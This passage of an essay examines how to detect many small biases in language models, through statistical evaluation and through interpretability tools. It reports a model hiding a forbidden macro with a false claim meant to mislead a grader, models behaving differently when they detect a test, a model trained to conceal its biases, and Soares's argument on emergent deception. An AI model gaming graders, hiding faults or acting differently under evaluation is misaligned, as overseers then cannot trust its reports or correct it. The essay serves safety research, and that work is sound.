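Many test sets contain only a few thousand questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, reports that even a two-point gap in accuracy is often within the noise on a set of that size. Harm can also build up before anyone can detect its cause. A one-point bias in a rate near 50% outweighs the random variation in the total after (0.5/0.01)² = 2,500 independent decisions, but detecting it reliably takes 40,000 answers from each model being compared.

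### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two prompts that are identical except for one detail, such as the user's name. Much of the variation between answers comes from the prompts, because some questions lead to more flattery than others. This variation cancels out when a tester compares two answers to the same question.

The number of pairs needed depends on how often the change flips the answer. If a yes-or-no answer flips in a share q of the pairs, detecting a difference of d takes about 8q/d² pairs. If half of all answers are yes, answers to unrelated prompts would differ half the time, so detecting a one-point difference would take 40,000 pairs, as before. If the answer flips in only 5% of pairs, 4,000 are enough. If it flips in 1%, a tester can detect a difference of a tenth of a point with 80,000 pairs instead of 4 million answers from each group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*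 (2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models, with testers asking both the same questions and analysing the difference on each one.

Pairs don't help if testers count related answers as independent. Five paraphrases of one question give less information than five separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported error is half its true size, a reported z-score of 1.96 should be 0.98, and the false alarm rate is 33% instead of 5%.

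### Pooling weak signals

Suppose a developer tests 25 tendencies that could each make an assistant's forecasts more optimistic, and every test gives a z-score of 1. Chance alone produces a score that high 16% of the time, so no single test is convincing. But if the tests are independent and no tendency is real, the sum of the 25 scores has a standard deviation of √25 = 5. The actual sum is 25, so the combined z-score is 25/5 = 5, which chance alone would reach about once in 3.5 million tries.

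This works only if the developer decided beforehand which direction counts as harmful. Pure noise gives a z-score that is on average 0.8 away from zero, in either direction. Someone who saw the results first and then found a reason to call each deviation harmful would get a combined score of about 4 from an unbiased model. Adding up the squares of the scores avoids this mistake because it ignores direction, but it misses the pattern because the squares here add up to 25, which is what noise gives on average.

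The combined score also assumes that the tests are independent. If each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the same model rated all the answers, the score falls from 5 to 2.7. A high combined score means only that the tendencies lean towards harm on average. It doesn't identify the ones responsible, and it gives a trivial tendency as much weight as a damaging one. To estimate the total harm, the developer would have to multiply each measured bias by the damage it does and add up the results.

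Testing many behaviours separately creates the opposite problem, false alarms. At a 5% significance threshold, a hundred tests of a model with no biases will produce five false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.4%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a hundred tests, the z-score must then exceed 3.48, and keeping the same chance of detection requires about 2.4 times as many answers. When *evalci* applied a correction of this kind to a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

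The Bonferroni correction would also filter out all 25 weak signals in the forecasting example. Anyone looking for aggregate misalignment therefore needs both a strict threshold for identifying a particular bias and a pooled score, planned in advance, for measuring the sum. They can check the procedure by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference it detects is a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a check. It also uses equivalence tests, which assess whether a difference is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. These tests are necessary because failing to find a bias in a small sample is poor evidence that it is absent.

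### Changing only the user's name

ChatGPT can store a user's first name, and in 2024 it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the name affects the answer. The researchers, at OpenAI, had the company's models answer the first messages of 1.1 million real chats for users with different names. Some names were typical of women and others of men, and some were typical of one of four racial or ethnic groups. They used only first messages because a different first reply would have changed what the user wrote next.

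There were too many answers for people to read, so the researchers used GPT-4o to compare them. Each prompt contained a request and two answers, and asked whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would have to go to which gender. The researchers ran each pair in both orders. In an earlier version, the prompt also stated which answer had gone to the woman and which to the man. GPT-4o then classified nearly every difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the labels. Hiding the labels reduced these false alarms.

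Random variation can look like prejudice too. Suppose a user asks for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time regardless of the user's name, a quarter of the pairs of responses will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter will do the opposite. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones, which gives zero in this case.

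On random English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher in open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2% when writing stories, while the other models averaged below 1% on every task. Answer quality did not differ significantly between groups. Before reinforcement learning, four of the models showed roughly 3 to 12 times as much of this bias, so reinforcement learning can reduce some biases even though it can also teach a model to flatter.

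For GPT-4o mini, the measured rate was about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written, so a tester who tried only the profile would have missed about half of the bias.

The researchers also looked for differences that were not obviously harmful. GPT-4o proposed features such as "uses simpler language" and then judged which answer in each pair fitted the description better. The answer for a female name was the simpler one 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Answers for female names were also slightly more concise and generic, with slightly fewer specific examples. With 100,000 prompts, the researchers could detect some shifts as small as 0.3 points.

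Several of these shifts point the same way, and each is too small for a user to notice, so in principle they could add up to less thorough help for women. But they all come from the same answers and the same rater, so they are not independent signals, and the separate test of quality found no gap. GPT-4o's ratings of simplicity were also unreliable. They had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.86 for gender stereotypes. In one case, GPT-4o rated one of two grammar corrections as simpler with complete confidence, while people slightly preferred the other. The 52.1% shows that GPT-4o can consistently detect a difference, but people might not.

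### Political slant

A request for help with a program should get the same answer whatever the user's name, so the names study had an obvious neutral point. Political questions have no such point. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model gives each answer a score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

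- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- amplifying the user's slant
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. All the models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

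OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because people rarely ask slanted political questions. If one answer in 200 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 2% of political answers showed bias.

The score on OpenAI's test also counts faults in either direction, unlike the net rate in the names study. A low score would not rule out a slight but consistent lean, like the nudges to the left or right that Burn-Murdoch found in the main chatbots, because such a lean might hardly affect the score.

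### Biases that models leave out of their reasoning

A reviewer who reads only a model's written reasoning could miss some of its biases. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that affect a model's decisions but that it rarely gives as a reason. They had seven models decide whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student.

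They also automated the choice of what to test. For each task, a language model read 30 applications and suggested attributes that might affect the decision, such as gender or a formal writing style. It then wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. The researchers counted how many decisions flipped in each direction. If b flipped one way and c the other, McNemar's test gives a z-score of (b − c)/√(b + c). They applied the Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes and set stricter thresholds for early looks at the data, since checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces more false positives. They discarded any attribute that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped decisions.

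In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loans when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion instead of a majority one. For one applicant, the model treated the debt as too high for the income in one version and as acceptable given good credit in the other. It mentioned religion in neither explanation, and a reviewer who saw only one of them would probably accept it.

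This result also shows the advantage of comparing pairs. The reported significance implies that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in one direction and 130 in the other, for a z-score of 4.9. In two separate groups of 2,500 applications with about half approved, the same difference would have given a z-score of 2.6, which would not have been significant after correcting for 50 attributes.

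The biases that passed every test ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minority applicants. Some of these results are different wordings of the same bias, so they are not all independent. The agreement between models is still important, because banks that used models from different companies would favour the same groups. The method also found biases that nobody had suggested in advance. Two of the models favoured loan applications written in a formal style, and one favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description mentioned no languages. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave it to others to judge whether a shift is unfair.

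To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes. The method detected 34 of the 40 planted biases and always identified the direction correctly. But it can find only biases that the first model proposes, and its strict thresholds miss the weakest ones. If misalignment is the sum of many small biases, these weak ones could make up much of the total.

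### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, started from harm to users instead of a particular bias. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mainly measured whether a conversation could have one of these effects, which they call disempowerment potential.

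They rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. A model that flatters or lets a small factual error pass has mild potential to distort beliefs, and one that confirms a delusion has severe potential. For value judgements, the scale runs from a user who occasionally asks for the model's opinion to one who trusts only its moral guidance. For actions, it runs from asking for advice on minor decisions to handing over many decisions in different areas of life. The ratings therefore describe the interaction between the user and the model, not just the model's disposition.

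The study covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest and summarised the relevant behaviour. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without identifying anyone. The researchers saw the rates and the group descriptions but not the conversations.

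The table uses rates from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column applies the severe rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a volume Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration.

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
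| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

At this volume, a rate below one in a thousand means nearly 28 million conversations a year with severe potential to distort beliefs. If these were spread evenly over users, someone who had one conversation a day would have a 24% chance of at least one within a year. But they are concentrated in certain subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A company's overall rate could therefore fall because more programmers used its model, even if the model's behavior didn't change.

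False alarms can greatly distort a rate this low. In a validation test, over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure would count a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would account for 50,000 of the 76,000 daily cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

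The mild cases are closest to the small biases that might add up, and the severe ones seem to grow out of similar behaviour. In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. Users typically sought agreement, received it and built on it, so most of these conversations escalated. In some severe cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' claims that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. This involves both repetition and interaction, since each confirmation encourages the user to make a stronger claim. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because users also play an active part.

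Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and, often, acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had typically sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted sending it.

### Trend and user ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The sharp rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, though the share kept rising gradually for months.

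Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Sensitive subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have made fewer basic errors for people to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Any of these changes could have raised the rate without Claude's behaviour getting worse.

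Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-ups than average. Their ratings fell below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But those who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. User ratings may therefore reward harm that people don't notice, though they can help to detect the rest.

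The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies. This hardly changed the rate of disempowering answers, so the reward model neither strengthened the tendency nor did much to remove it.

Anthropic's later study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy more directly, in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's first assessment and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations with similar pressure. In a test that continued real conversations in which older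 models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships and also improved on other subjects. Because the models also differed in many other ways, Anthropic does not claim that this training caused the improvement.

### Raters with the same blind spots

Collecting more conversations reduces random error but not the rater's bias. Claude rated Claude in both of Anthropic's studies, and GPT models rated GPT models in both of OpenAI's. Suppose a model flatters in 10% of its answers and the rater misses 30% of those. The measured rate is 7%. If flattery falls to 5%, the measured rate falls to 3.5%, and the tester correctly concludes that flattery has halved. But the measured rate also falls to 3.5% if the model still flatters in 10% of its answers but does so more subtly, so that the rater misses 65% of them. The tester would then wrongly conclude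 that flattery has halved. This error is more likely when similar models grade both the training answers and the final test.

Using another company's model as the rater may not help. Eloundou and colleagues tried Llama and Claude models, which overall agreed with human ratings no better than GPT-4o did. Models from different companies could also share a blind spot, just as they share a preference for model-written text.

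A better check is to have people label a sample, then use their labels to estimate h, the share of real cases the rater flags, and f, the share of other cases it flags. The true rate is then (measured rate − f)/(h − f). With a measured rate of 9%, h = 80% and f = 3%, the true rate is 7.8%. This works only if the sample resembles the rest of the data and the people labelling it don't share the rater's bias. With flattery they may well share it, since people often rate flattering answers highly.

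Privacy makes the rater's mistakes harder to find. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use its private analysis tool and found that the results were sensitive to how the researchers worded their questions. The groups first tried their questions on public conversations, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude, and nobody could read those conversations to see what had gone wrong.

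### No agreed neutral point

Whether small biases add up or cancel depends on their direction, so a tester has to know what counts as zero bias. There are several possible standards, and a model could pass one and fail another. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate political objectivity, but even these did not score zero on its own test. Anthropic uses paired prompts to check whether a model treats comparable requests from different political sides alike. Users' impressions could also serve as a standard. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models.

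Sycophancy has the same problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have used the word for anything from agreeing with false claims to not questioning how a user frames a situation, so the rates vary widely. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found rates from 5% to 56% across 17 models, using 290,460 answers about everyday advice. Comparing these rates with Anthropic's 9% wouldn't show much about which models flatter more, because the two studies counted different things.

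A test that looks for faults in only one direction can reward overcorrection. *FIGS* (2026) used 390 scenarios to test for sycophancy and 110 to test whether a model was too cold when a user deserved support. Instructing the models to be factual made all eight less sycophantic but colder. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic without this instruction, but it failed 26.4% of the tests for coldness, while the others failed at most 5.5%.

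Testers can avoid some of these problems by using the same method to compare two versions of a model, because a fixed error in the neutral point cancels out. They can tell whether a bias has grown or shrunk, but not whether it is above or below zero.

### Tests that differ from ordinary use

Some models behave better when they think someone is testing them, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment. If such a model recognises most of the tests, a million test answers will give a very precise estimate of how often it misbehaves when tested, rather than how often it does so in ordinary conversations.

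Conversations from ordinary use, like those in the disempowerment study, largely avoid this problem because users, not testers, wrote the prompts. The names study comes close, because it used real requests and changed only a name. Arcuschin and colleagues used artificial loan applications, some with unlikely combinations, such as a Hispanic-sounding name with a Hindu affiliation. A model that took such an application for a discrimination test might favour minorities more than it would if a real bank were using it.

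Short tests can mislead even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophancy failures, and 99% of the most severe, came after the first reply. A test that used only first messages, as the names study did, would have missed nearly all of them.

### Harm that comes later

Someone who follows a chatbot's advice and loses a friend may never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore expect they underestimated actual harm. They also could not follow users from one conversation to the next. Anthropic points out that transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the user would have asked instead.

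Interviews could answer some of these questions, but to measure a small average effect, a company would have to give randomly chosen users a less sycophantic model and follow both them and users of the ordinary model for long enough. Suppose 5% of people with the less sycophantic model lose a close friendship within a year, and 5.1% of those with the ordinary one do. Among 100 million users, that difference would mean 100,000 lost friendships a year. By Lehr's rule for sample sizes, detecting it would take about 770,000 people in each group.

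## Looking inside the model for a tendency spread over many parts

Measuring a slight bias from behaviour takes a huge sample, and a rater with the same bias may not notice it. Looking inside the model could in principle avoid both problems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that looking inside models might let people block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) describes a future in which developers switch off the parts of a model that cause it to cheat or deceive.

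If inspection were that reliable, developers could align a model by training it, checking it for misalignment, correcting what they found and checking again. They would not have to wait for harm to appear, or wonder whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

### Searching for one circuit

The simplest check is to look for the circuit behind each kind of misbehaviour, but this fails if many parts each contribute a little. Suppose an assistant would agree with a user's mistake 10% of the time, but 1,000 neurons each add 0.002 to the score for agreeing. Together they add 2, raising the rate to 45%. Removing one neuron lowers the rate by only 0.05 percentage points, and removing five lowers it by 0.25. A researcher who ranked all the neurons by their effect would find none that stood out. By contrast, replacing five attention heads removed most of the misaligned answers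 in two of Haseeb and Tahir's three models.

A feature with an alarming label may also help restrain the model. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts how Anthropic investigated attempts by Claude Mythos Preview to hack the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. When the researchers blocked them, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using those features to recognise and avoid risky actions.

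If developers try to correct the tendency by penalising the model during training whenever a certain direction is active, the model may learn to represent the same concept in another way. The check would then find nothing, even though the behaviour remained.

### Deception without a deceptive part

Nate Soares, in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), argues that an AI system could come to deceive people by combining ways of thinking that are each useful and not deceptive in themselves. He was responding to researchers who thought developers could simply train AI systems not to deceive. In his view, deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving its operators would help a system reach its objectives, that is a fact about the world, and capable problem-solvers are good at finding and using such facts.

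Developers could train a system to drop any thought that resembles planning a deception. But it would also learn general methods, such as restating a problem more abstractly, and these might lead it to the same plan in a form that its training against deception did not cover. The system needs these methods for ordinary work, so training them away would cripple it. Early success is weak evidence of lasting honesty, because the system might seem honest only until it got better at combining what it knows. Soares thinks developers could solve this either by building a system whose objectives deception would not serve or by understanding its thinking well enough to notice when it starts to combine methods in this way.

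This is a case of interaction, but it differs from aggregate misalignment because the methods have no bias towards deception, and the system's objectives make the deceptive combination worth finding. A kludge of mild habits may have no such objective, so Soares's argument better fits the rival picture, in which the system has a single goal. It is also a thought experiment, and he calls his own example unlikely and overly specific. But his point about inspection applies to both pictures, since someone who checked the parts one at a time would approve them all.

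### The long tail

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raised another problem in 2025, which is that models seem to contain a "long tail" of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviour alongside some clean structure that people can interpret. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part, though he isn't sure.

That guess is plausible for deception that requires planning, since the many steps of a plan have to be consistent. It is less reassuring about small biases, because a slight preference for fluent text or a slight reluctance to mention problems requires no planning and could easily consist of many special cases. Still, Vennemeyer and colleagues found distinct directions for sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, at least on simple questions, so mild tendencies are not always this scattered.

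Nanda also points out that it is hard to prove something is absent. Researchers who find a mechanism for deception have learned something important, but if they find none, they may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or even 99.99%. One reply is that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Nanda finds this reasonable in principle but doubts it is practical, and he does not know what might emerge from combining many parts that each make sense.

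He therefore recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several. Suppose a check of a model's outputs misses 20% of bad cases and a check of its internal activity misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of bad cases get past both. If the internal check misses every case that the output check misses, 20% get past both, the same as with the output check alone. An imperfect internal check is most useful when it misses different cases from the people or models that read the outputs.

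### Arithmetic from many small rules

Arithmetic is an example of a task that a model can do well without any single part doing the whole job. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues studied how several open language models add, subtract, multiply and divide. They found that a small share of the neurons accounted for most of the models' arithmetic ability, and that each of these neurons followed a simple rule linking a pattern in the numbers to a set of possible answers. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". They found neither a general procedure like the one children learn nor a memorised table of answers.

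Such a bag of rules can produce an exact answer. For example, when the model adds 47 and 38, one neuron might respond to sums in the eighties by adding a point to every number from 80 to 89. Another might respond when the last digits add up to something ending in 5, and add a point to every number ending in 5. Only 85 gets both points, so the model answers 85, although neither neuron picks out that number by itself. With many such rules, removing one usually reduces the top answer's lead without changing the answer.

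Later work found more order than the phrase suggests. In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that three open models represent numbers as points on a helix, a spiral that records a number's size and its position in repeating cycles, such as its last digit. The models add two numbers by combining their helices. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another works out that its last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

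A behaviour can therefore look like many unrelated rules at the level of neurons and still have a short description at another level. The same could be true of a small bias. But researchers who study addition know the right answer to every sum, so they can tell when they have explained how a model adds. To study flattery or optimism, they would first have to agree on what an unbiased answer is.

### Directions for character traits

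A direction can summarise a tendency without locating it in any one part, because it can combine the activity of thousands of neurons. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a largely automatic way to find persona vectors, their name for directions that correspond to character traits. They mainly studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, in two small open models.

For sycophancy, a language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as to please the user at all costs or to be candid, along with a set of questions. The model under study answers each question under both kinds of instruction. A judge model then removes answers that don't show the intended behaviour. The persona vector, like the directions in Haseeb and Tahir's study, is a difference between two averages:

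v = average activity in sycophantic answers − average activity in candid answers

To read the trait in a new text, they measure how far the activity h points along v, which is (h · v)/|v|.

The same reading can flag training data before anyone trains on it. For each example, the researchers compare the reading for the answer in the data with the reading for the model's own answer. The average difference predicts how much training on the data will strengthen the trait. In a large collection of real chats, examples that scored high for sycophancy included requests for romantic role-play. Some flagged examples did not look problematic and had passed screening by a language model.

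This method is well suited to slight shifts because it gives each text a number that can be averaged with the others. Suppose 100,000 training examples push towards sycophancy by 0.01 standard deviations on average. No single example would stand out, but the average would be 3.2 standard errors above zero. Comparing two models is harder. Detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 40,000 texts from each model if the texts are unrelated. If both models respond to the same prompts and their readings have a correlation of 0.95, about 2,000 prompts are enough.

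The main weakness is that the vector comes from answers to instructions that demand the trait, and everyday flattery might involve a different pattern. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that readings taken before the model answered predicted its behaviour well across prompts that openly encouraged or discouraged a trait, but less well among prompts of the same kind. They warned that the readings may be less reliable for subtle changes. A vector from an old model may also fit its successor badly, and someone has to think of the trait before looking for it.

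Several traits can be read together. If each trait k has its own direction v_k of length 1 and does harm in proportion to a weight w_k, the total is

w₁(h · v₁) + w₂(h · v₂) + … = h · (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)

The sum of many readings is thus a reading along one combined direction, even if the traits have nothing else in common. Testers could therefore measure summation inside a model if they knew how much weight to give each trait, which they would also need to know to pool weak signals from behaviour. This doesn't work when traits interact. If a model overstates its checks and then reviews its own work leniently, no single direction read at one moment would measure the harm, because it depends on both habits together and they act at different times.

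### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can also look for tendencies that nobody has named in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool with two modules, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the model's internal activity at one point in a text and describes it in words. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activity is close to the original.

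This reward does not depend on whether the description is true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both modules on ordinary summaries of text. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activity. Their descriptions often contained false details, such as a quotation that was not in the text, but were usually right about the general theme. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby points.

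Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions showed that it had inferred, from very little evidence, that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, where the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. In another audit, Mythos Preview used a macro in a script although its instructions forbade macros, and included a line stating that it had used none. In the descriptions, that line appeared as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's output did not mention this. So at least some deception in current models is explicit enough to read, unlike the kind Soares fears.

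The most relevant test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately given many small faults. They trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, then trained it to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. Some were trivial, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as not suggesting that someone see a doctor. AI agents then investigated the model to explain its behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any training data, but they did not find significantly more of the individual faults than agents without one.

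The tool is thus better at naming what faults have in common than at listing them. This model's faults were linked because the researchers had taught it that they were all examples of reward-model bias. A model with 47 unrelated biases would contain no such idea for the verbalizer to report. The result also depended on the layer studied. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on a later layer, its output mentioned particular biases but not the idea that united them.

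The descriptions could easily omit a slight, constant shift. The reconstructor can learn to add anything that is always present, so mentioning the shift doesn't improve the reconstruction. Even if the shift is present only some of the time, omitting it increases the training penalty very little, because the penalty is based on squared error. Omitting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations adds a squared error of only 0.0004 of the variance along that direction.

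Counting what the descriptions mention works better. To study whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but the rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model's output never expressed any suspicion. The rate rose when they strengthened a direction for this awareness and fell when they weakened it. More realistic prompts never raised the rate.

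The researchers recommend such rates only for comparing one condition with another, and a developer could compare two models' rates of flattery this way. But detecting a rise from 4% to 5% of transcripts would take nearly 7,000 transcripts from each model, or about 340,000 descriptions. The comparison would also work only if the model represented the flattery as flattery. A judge model that favours model-written text because the text is easy for it to predict may not represent that preference in a form that can be put into words.

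### Most neurons have one main job

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neural networks are far easier to read than most researchers had believed. The usual view was that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, a phenomenon called superposition. A well-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

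*I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes Cammarata's estimates for the open model Qwen3-32B, which count each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models. He thinks neurons acquire extra meanings by generalising, as when one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Anthropic researchers independently reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

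In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Some of that progress comes from better tools. *I Can See Everything* calls the work an important advance but warns against comparing the old 1.7% directly with a newer figure of 90%. Some OpenAI employees called the essay a historic moment, while other researchers were much less impressed.

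Nanda replied that understanding some of what a neuron does would not guarantee a complete picture. He suggested that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata also expects "deception" to consist of smaller building blocks. He thinks it may be easier to map the whole network and then measure deception than to search for deception directly, because each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword.

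### Why readable parts can have an unreadable sum

Even a complete map of this kind might miss small biases. A label such as "detects pointed shapes" describes a neuron's main function, but a small bias might come from effects the label leaves out. Suppose 10,000 neurons each raise or lower the score for agreeing with a user by 1 unit as part of their main function, with random signs. Their total is typically about 100 units in either direction. If each neuron also raises the score by 0.01 units for reasons its label doesn't mention, those effects add another 100 units. Labels that capture 99% of what every neuron does could therefore miss half of the total.

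Studying combinations of neurons makes the task much larger. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter, but a list of neuron labels doesn't show which ones do.

Inspecting a random sample of neurons also provides only weak evidence that a tendency is absent. If an auditor inspected 500 random neurons and found none that contributed to flattery, up to 0.6% of all neurons might still do so, at the usual 95% confidence. In GPT-2 XL that would be about 1,800 neurons, more than enough to make the 1,000 small contributions in the example.

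Researchers may be able to measure the sum of many small biases even if nobody can explain it. They can calculate each neuron's direct effect on the score of any word from the vector that the neuron adds, then add these effects over all neurons and average the totals over many texts. They would miss indirect effects, where one neuron changes what later ones do. They would also learn only about the texts they had tried, whereas with an explanation they might be able to predict what the model would do elsewhere.

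### From complete explanations to monitoring

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical safety problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change in December 2026, less than two months after Cammarata's essay.

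Lindsey gives several reasons for Anthropic's decision. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going well. Newer models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, have made it necessary to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

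Investigations that start from striking incidents are unlikely to uncover slight tendencies, and a monitor that looks for alarming activity could miss them too. For example, a monitor might measure the model's activity along a direction for sycophancy in every conversation and raise an alarm whenever a reading is more than four standard deviations above the old model's average. If the readings follow a bell curve, the old model sets off about 32 alarms per million conversations. A new model whose readings are all 0.02 standard deviations higher sets off about 34, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

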